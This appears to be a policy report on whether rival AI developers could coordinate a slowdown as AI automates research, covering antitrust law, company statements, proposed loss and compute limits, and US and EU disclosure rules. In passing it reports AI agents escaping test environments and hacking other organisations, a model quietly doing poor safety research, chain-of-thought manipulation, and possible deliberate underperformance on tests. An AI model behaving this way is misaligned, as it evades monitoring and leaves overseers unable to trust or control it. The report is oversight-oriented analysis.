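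Cheating would also be easy to hide. A company could announce a pause and release nothing new while its agents kept improving an internal model. A large training run takes many chips and a lot of electricity, but a search for better algorithms using small experiments could look like ordinary work. METR's inspection of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can detect a change of pace if they see a company's internal data. But that inspection took about 11 weeks, which could be far too slow once self-improvement speeds up. Inspectors would therefore need to be inside the companies before the agreement began.

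Employees could also report cheating, and a company that breaks a promise to pause risks losing researchers it can't easily replace. Some senior staff already want a coordinated slowdown. However, this pressure works best before AI takes over the research, because resignations would hurt a company much less if it had a superhuman AI researcher.

The opportunity to agree may last only months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is already too far ahead of safety research prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. Late talks may fail even if earlier ones would have succeeded. Companies could avoid this by agreeing, before anyone knows who will be leading, on what would trigger a pause.

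Coordination is easier when few companies have to agree. In March 2026 the White House economic official Ryan Baasch counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five companies form ten pairs that would have to trust or check each other, while twenty would form 190. But five may still be too many to rely on trust alone. If a company thinks each of its four rivals is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four pause is only 41%, barely above the 40% needed in the first example.

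Investors are another obstacle. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week when company leaders called for a slowdown. Investors would object less to a joint pause than to a unilateral one, because a company that paused would not lose customers to competitors, but it would still delay revenue for the whole industry, which would have to keep paying for data centres.

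Companies may also distrust the government that would oversee a deal. Officials could leak technical secrets, favour a competitor or demand control of the technology for military use. But companies can't avoid governments altogether, because they need permits and grid connections for their data centres and help protecting their models from foreign intelligence services. This dependence gives a government considerable leverage, which it could use to demand either a slowdown or faster progress.

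### Competition law

US antitrust law may forbid a joint pause even if every company wants one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop and release products.

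A court that did consider the reasons for an agreement might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently, since its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

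The design of a pause affects its legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, more if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and the most if the companies sign an agreement with one another. The commitments, notifications and checks that would make companies trust a pause are also the evidence a court would use to show that they had made an illegal agreement.

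Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei on September 12, and that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The case may fail.

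In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Even telling one another how fast their models are improving therefore carries some legal risk.

The companies could ask for an antitrust exemption, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of such requests (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarises the views of a panel of competition specialists, hardly any of whom wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. For instance, companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter,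 which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so its summary isn't a representative survey.

Such a letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because if the law required every developer to stop at a certain capability level, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. But Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Competition law is therefore a strong reason to doubt that companies will make a binding deal among themselves, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would slow down together under government rules.

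### Chinese developers

Even if American companies could agree, they might fear losing their lead to Chinese developers outside the deal. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) turns this worry into a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Here ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. Suppose ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, so each scores 0. If one stops while the other goes on to 15, the one that stopped scores −5. The paper concludes that both sides will cut safety work to the minimum they can get away with.

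The best reply follows from the same formula. If both countries stop at 10 instead of going on to 15, each still scores 0, so neither loses any security by slowing down together. The formula explains why a country wouldn't pause alone, but it allows for a joint pause if each country can check on the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. The states weigh the winner's advantage against the harm from an AI that nobody controls, so the result again depends on how dangerous they believe superintelligence to be.

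American companies could also slow down somewhat without any Chinese agreement. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their pace, American companies could work at half speed for a year, or stop for six months, before losing the lead. They would probably hesitate to use all that time, because they can't be sure how far behind the Chinese developers' internal models are.

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments might still not cover everyone in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two equal players, in line with the rivalry between the two countries, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. The number of chips needed limits how many can compete at the frontier, though better algorithms would reduce that number over time.

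### Simulation exercises

Formulas leave out misunderstandings, domestic politics and bluffing. Tabletop exercises include them by having people play the decision-makers. In one called Intelligence Rising, participants play countries such as the United States and China or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They decide what to research, whom to make deals with and how to respond to crises as AI becomes more powerful. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races between players tended to be destabilising. Players made international agreements but repeatedly struggled to keep them intact.

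This fits the theory, in which making a deal is easier than enforcing it. But the findings are the organisers' impressions, not results from a controlled experiment. The designers also chose how dangerous AI would be and how much players gained by leading, and in the two-company example those numbers determine whether the companies coordinate. Participants know they are in a game and have no money or career at stake, so they may cooperate more readily than real executives would, or take more risks to make the game exciting.

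The results of exercises based on the AI Futures Project's scenarios depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In one run, the organisers made the American government unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, they gave those qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily. China had much less influence over the leading companies, most of which are American. Two runs can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the US government's attitude could matter more than relations between the companies.

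*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND, an American research organisation, ran an AI crisis scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants acted as the senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommended what the government should do. The exercise can reveal gaps in official plans, but it reveals less about whether companies would accept a limit, because the participants were playing government officials.

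An exercise with the real decision-makers would be more informative. Axios reported in May that Anthropic's institute has asked how to test company leaders, boards and governments with a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion. Such a drill could show whether the companies know whom to call, what information they would hand over and how long a joint decision takes. But in a drill, executives might agree to a pause that they would reject if a real lead were at stake.

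### The Asilomar precedent

Scientists have paused a promising technology before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but to keep holding off on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these principles in 1976.

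Asilomar shows that competitors can pause before any disaster and without proof that one is likely. Biologists competed intensely for discoveries, and a laboratory that ignored the letter might have gained a head start. But the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted less than a year before the meeting replaced it with rules. Most of the researchers worked at universities and there was hardly any biotechnology industry yet, so, in terms of the two-company example, there was little to gain from continuing alone.

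Enforcement was also easier because many American biologists depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which could withdraw them from anyone who broke the guidelines. Private companies did not have to follow those guidelines, though many chose to. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has the same power over them. A government would have to rely on its control of permits, electricity and chip exports, or pass a law.

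## What companies and their employees have said they would do

Whether rival companies would slow down together depends on what each believes about the danger and what it expects the others to do. Public statements are the most direct evidence of both. During 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for slowing AI development or for creating the means to do so. They disagree about who a limit should apply to, what should trigger it and whether a government should make the final decision.

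### Promises from before 2026

The oldest relevant promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

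This goes further than a joint pause, because OpenAI would stop competing altogether. But it binds only OpenAI, which also decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks there is a more than 60% chance that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028, so the two-year condition may be nearly met. But OpenAI could say it is just as close, and then the clause would not apply. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound.

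OpenAI's later *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) proposes that the leading companies agree on safety principles and share ways to reduce racing and what they learn about new risks. It does not offer to stand aside. OpenAI also expected to work closely with the executive branches of several countries on self-improving AI. It left open whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, and wanted safety research to inform that decision. It wanted hardly any new regulation for AI at about the level of late 2025.

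The companies' safety frameworks are more specific about automated research. Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. AI reaches the lower one when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches the upper one when it fully automates AI research, or when, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt development at the upper level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can replace any Google AI team at a similar cost. If AI reaches either threshold, the framework calls for tighter security and a documented argument that the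 remaining risk is acceptable.

Each framework binds only one company, and that company judges whether it has crossed a threshold. Competition has also weakened some of the promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. The frameworks commit the companies to reporting, and OpenAI's also commits it to halting on its own, but none commits a company to slow down jointly with a rival.

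### The July letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

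The letter is not binding and sets no conditions that would trigger a slowdown. The signatories asked for the ability to carry out a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself, so someone who expects never to need a pause could sign it. The letter does point towards a joint slowdown, because the missing tools would include ways for companies and countries to check on one another.

Many of the signatories run the research in question, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Their signatures are good evidence that concern reaches the top of these companies. An ordinary Anthropic employee also took little risk by signing, since the chief executive had signed too.

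Some signatories went further in personal comments, which do not represent their employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also valued the letter for helping to create common knowledge, where everyone knows about the concern and knows that the others know. Common knowledge could be enough to change what companies do in a stag hunt, where each company would pause if it expected the rest to. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

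### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on September 6, the same day the company released its first figures on automated research. He hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) quotes the essay at length in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

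Pachocki gave a technical reason. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's newest model can manipulate this text, and models can now complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on progress. His trigger is therefore a company's loss of confidence in its own monitoring, and outsiders could not easily observe that loss.

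In the longer term, he wanted the voluntary safety frameworks to become compulsory, and auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce them. That would go well beyond consultation, but he was describing a policy he favours rather than committing OpenAI to anything.

Pachocki also writes in the essay that he considers the need for defensive systems the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The essay doesn't make clear when the case for speed would outweigh the case for slowing down. For example, if a rival's model suddenly became much better at hacking, the same reasoning could support either pausing or speeding up.

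### September 12

Six days later, the heads of four competing companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote of Amodei's essay that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

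The essay itself has more content than the endorsements. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists the steps that Amodei proposed:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments bring in authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

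The first step is an outside check, and the others are joint slowdowns. Amodei thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Estimates of that lead vary, so two companies could accept this limit and still disagree by months about how much they could slow down.

Companies have committed most clearly to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic plans to bring in several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI leads. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz considers the agreements OpenAI signed in November weaker than that pledge.

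Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains how such a promise could prove empty. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is enthusiastic about the idea, but evaluators might lack the access or staff they need, or a company might read their findings and carry on as planned. Apollo proposes that a company state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. A claim such as "our monitors catch most sabotage" is specific enough to test, unlike "we take safety seriously".

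### Staff fears and the calls of November 30

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Some want to stop training new models entirely, while others think the problems are fixable. Axios gave no number, so it is unclear whether these employees are a majority. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei later confirmed parts of the report.

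Holding back a release would not stop self-improvement, because companies use their newest models internally to do research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Stopping training, as some people want, would affect self-improvement directly.

Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's co-founders spoke out again on November 30. The table, based on VandeHei and Allen, lists what each asked for.

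| | Who would have to comply | What would trigger a limit | Deepest coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | developers covered by a US law | finishing a new model, or a government decision to block it | government has the final say |
| Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | companies that share the limits | reaching a set level of ability without proven safeguards | joint slowing |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | countries that join a global pact | not specified | not specified |

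Amodei went furthest, suggesting that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments and audits, and that officials be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their reason would apply even if alignment research succeeded: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments.

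One of Amodei's suggestions, aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement, is that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If each model takes six months to develop with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months at most, and probably less, because staff could keep working with the older model. If AI later cut development to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to as much as four months. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop proportionally more when development is faster. It also sets a minimum length for each cycle, which, as Toby Ord showed, rules out unlimited improvement by any fixed date. Progress could still be very fast, because the wait doesn't limit how much better each model may be than the last.

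### Pachocki's common limits

The most concrete proposal from within OpenAI uses pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Pachocki made it on November 22, in the essay that released OpenAI's loss record. It would work as follows:

1. Developers adopt loss, together with other measurements, as a common yardstick.
2. They agree on a first limit that no developer's models may cross.
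3. They agree on a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading the chain of thought.
4. Once they reach the milestone, they may go past the limit, and they set the next one.

Pachocki did not set the first limit, but he expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's test is between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that test, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, as a geometric mean. That probability rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68.

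This measure is attractive because a developer can predict when it will reach the limit. Loss falls fairly predictably with scale, so a company can forecast it before paying for a large training run, whereas it may not discover a dangerous ability until the model exists. Mowshowitz reports that Altman endorsed the idea and connected it with the voluntary accord that companies had signed at the White House in September. When critics raised technical problems, however, several OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal, according to Davidmanheim. By December 7 Pachocki was more insistent, telling MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point."

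Companies would first have to measure loss on the same text in the same units. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. They worry more about unseen progress, because a company under a limit could keep finding better algorithms without using them. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a one-year freeze, the company could train a model with three times the effective compute as soon as the freeze ended. Someone who stole the algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement, could make the same jump earlier.

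Larsen and colleagues also suspect that further post-training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a limit on pretraining would leave the most important route open. They still favour the limit, because companies could amend a weak standard later, but only if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's essay does not say who the judge would be.

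### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed the data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected to using loss as a limit for three reasons.

His main objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

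| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

With a limit at 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was far more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, which makes the loss infinite. The model would comply with any limit, though it could do almost everything that other models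 do. An auditor would spot that trick, but a subtler one might be hard to tell apart from a legitimate change in training. Auditors would need to read the training code and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability.

Kaplan's third objection is that if the rules restrained only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so a badly designed exercise can teach it to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of these training exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

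Kaplan would track four measures instead of a single limit: loss, a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators embedded in each company would check the numbers. He thinks these measures would complement Amodei's waiting period, which would apply to internal models that could advance the frontier.

This answers the first and third objections better than the second. A company can make a model do badly on a capability test as easily as it can worsen the model's loss, and the model might deliberately underperform if it recognised the test. The speed-up of research matters most for self-improvement, but even with 11 weeks of access, METR could only estimate it roughly. Kaplan's set of measures covers more of the dangers than Pachocki's single number, but it is harder to apply and leaves more room for dispute.

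Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan supports publishing loss. Another commentator, Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, rejects capability limits of either kind because they leave AI research unrestrained. He would limit the compute that companies may use. Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. A compute limit based on the size of training runs could therefore miss important models too.

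### How far to believe them

A company's statement is good evidence of its intentions if a company that didn't mean it would be unlikely to make it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would join a pause. If 90% of willing companies and 80% of unwilling ones would endorse a popular essay, an endorsement raises that probability to only 53%. If 60% of willing companies but just 20% of unwilling ones would give competitors valuable data, giving the data raises it from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the September 12 statements are weaker evidence than some of what accompanied them.

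OpenAI's release of its loss record is the best example of a statement that put the company making it at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz accepts that helping competitors in this way was a real sacrifice. The release may also have helped OpenAI, since a steep improvement in pretraining impresses investors and recruits. The endorsements exposed all four companies to an antitrust suit within a week. Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have other reasons for putting off a share sale. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they have since delayed some training, which is stronger evidence than any essay if the delays set them back as much as they say.

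The calls for legislation are harder to interpret. Amodei asked for a law that could stop Anthropic from training its next model, which few businesses do. But a company risks little by asking if Congress is unlikely to agree. VandeHei and Allen observe that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In that time, a company could earn a reputation for responsibility without accepting any of the limits the law would have imposed.

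David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to keep out smaller ones. Audits and embedded evaluators are largely fixed costs. If they came to $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but half the revenue of a startup with $40 million. The objection is much stronger against rules that cover every developer than against a limit that only the few most capable models could reach. A waiting period would also set back the leading companies more than anyone else.

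The two suspicions are hard to reconcile. Companies that want the rules in order to hurt competitors must hope that Congress passes them, and would then have to follow them, while companies that are only posing must expect Congress to do nothing. Companies that expected some restriction also had good reason to propose one they could accept, a motive that fits both the timing and the wording of the endorsements. Berkowitz points out that the September endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, with legislators pressing for action and Senator Bernie Sanders proposing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A company with this motive might willingly comply with moderate rules but fight hard against a ban.

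Self-interest also doesn't explain the details of the proposals very well. Kaplan's measures would make it possible to cap overall ability, and because Anthropic's models have recently led on capability indices, such a cap could stop Anthropic before its rivals. OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly, so its own proposal might soon restrict it. But neither company has said at what number it would stop.

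The conditions that company leaders attach matter more than whether the leaders are sincere. Amodei wants a law that covers everyone and a pace that preserves the lead over China. Altman wants limits that the whole field accepts, and Hassabis wants governments to help settle the details. Each condition is reasonable for a company that fears losing its lead, but it also lets the company carry on if somebody else doesn't act. In September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both could answer that they would slow down if the others did, but in a prisoner's dilemma that promise would not hold without checks.

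Their attitude to checks is therefore more informative than their support for a slower pace. The companies have made their strongest commitments on outside evaluators, and Kaplan included evaluators in his plan for measuring the frontier. The Rupture Brief found no mention of an outside verifier in either Pachocki's essay on common limits or the memo by Altman and Brockman. Until OpenAI names one, its rivals would have to trust its claim that it was keeping to a limit measured on its private code.

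## What governments require and how they have responded

A government could act as the outside judge that the companies' proposals lack, but it would first have to know what is happening inside them. As of early December 2026, no US law specifically requires a company to tell anyone that AI has taken over its research. The European Union has stronger powers, but lawyers dispute whether those powers cover unreleased models.

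### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes the most detailed American duties now in force. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have extra duties.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it has to cover models that only their own staff use. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of such risks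 from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential.

A "critical safety incident" requires a faster report, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra quietly did poor work on safety research might not qualify.

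New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the state amended the act in March to match most of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the quarterly summaries. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules to implement the act. The department might be able to use that power to ask about automated research without a new law.

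California and New York chose transparency over direct control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares SB 53's statement of intent that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Neither law lets an official order a company to stop training a model.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. It concludes that neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

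The compute threshold leaves another gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so they fall outside the reporting rules if the company counts operations the way SB 53 does. The law encourages companies to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

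Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices that AI has taken over a team's research would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, and automating research isn't illegal.

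### The EU's disputed research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2. The act requires companies that build the most capable models to assess and limit the dangers those models pose, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The first test of these powers began in October, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

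Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers who favour a broad exemption argue that the act therefore doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

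This dispute matters more for self-improvement than the incidents do. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, a company could have an unreleased model run most of its research for a year without coming under the act. The best argument against this reading is that a company whose model writes its code and runs its experiments every day is using the model, not just testing it. But much of that use takes place in California, so the Commission would also have to explain why European law applies there.

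### The voluntary federal system

On June 2, President Trump signed an order on frontier AI that concentrates on cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

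Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The order is a poor way to detect self-improvement for two reasons. Its test measures hacking ability, so a model could transform AI research without qualifying, although models that are good at one are often good at the other. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, and if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, that model has no release date.

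The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, and an official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House still hadn't published it by September 10, so outsiders couldn't check what the government was asking for or whether a company had complied.

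### An unreleased model that doubles research speed

Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue finishes training a model on January 4, 2027, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and keeps it internal. Two weeks later, the company's staff find that research is going twice as fast. The model has hurt nobody and, as far as anyone can tell, deceived nobody.

No US authority has to hear about the doubling itself. The table shows what could still lead to a report.

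| Authority | What leads to a report | When | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | every three months, or on the company's own schedule | $1 million |
| California | a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million |
| New York | an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | every three months, or on an agreed schedule | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
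| New York | a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Commission | a formal request for information | when the Commission asks | 3% of yearly sales |
| US federal government | nothing | never | none |

If the company sent its last summary to California on January 2, the next is due in early April. By then, the company will have done research that would have taken almost six months at its old pace. The summary also concerns catastrophic risk, so it could leave out the speed of research. At ten times the old pace, a company would make five months of progress within the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, and a month of progress within the 72-hour deadline.

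Another EU rule that might apply requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model it will offer in Europe passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission would then know that a large model existed, but not how it had affected the company's research.

A company's own promises can create a stronger duty, because SB 53 allows fines for large developers that break their published frameworks. Anthropic's safety framework already treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold. If a large developer included this threshold in the framework it publishes under SB 53, ignoring it would be illegal. However, the developer could rewrite the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

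Investors might hear about the doubling before safety officials do, because companies that sell shares to the public have to describe serious risks to their business. This is why Anthropic warned in its share filing that it might soon meet its threshold.

The American penalties are too small to deter a company of this size. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which the company earns in about ten and a half minutes. The EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion, but the Commission would first have to win the argument about research.

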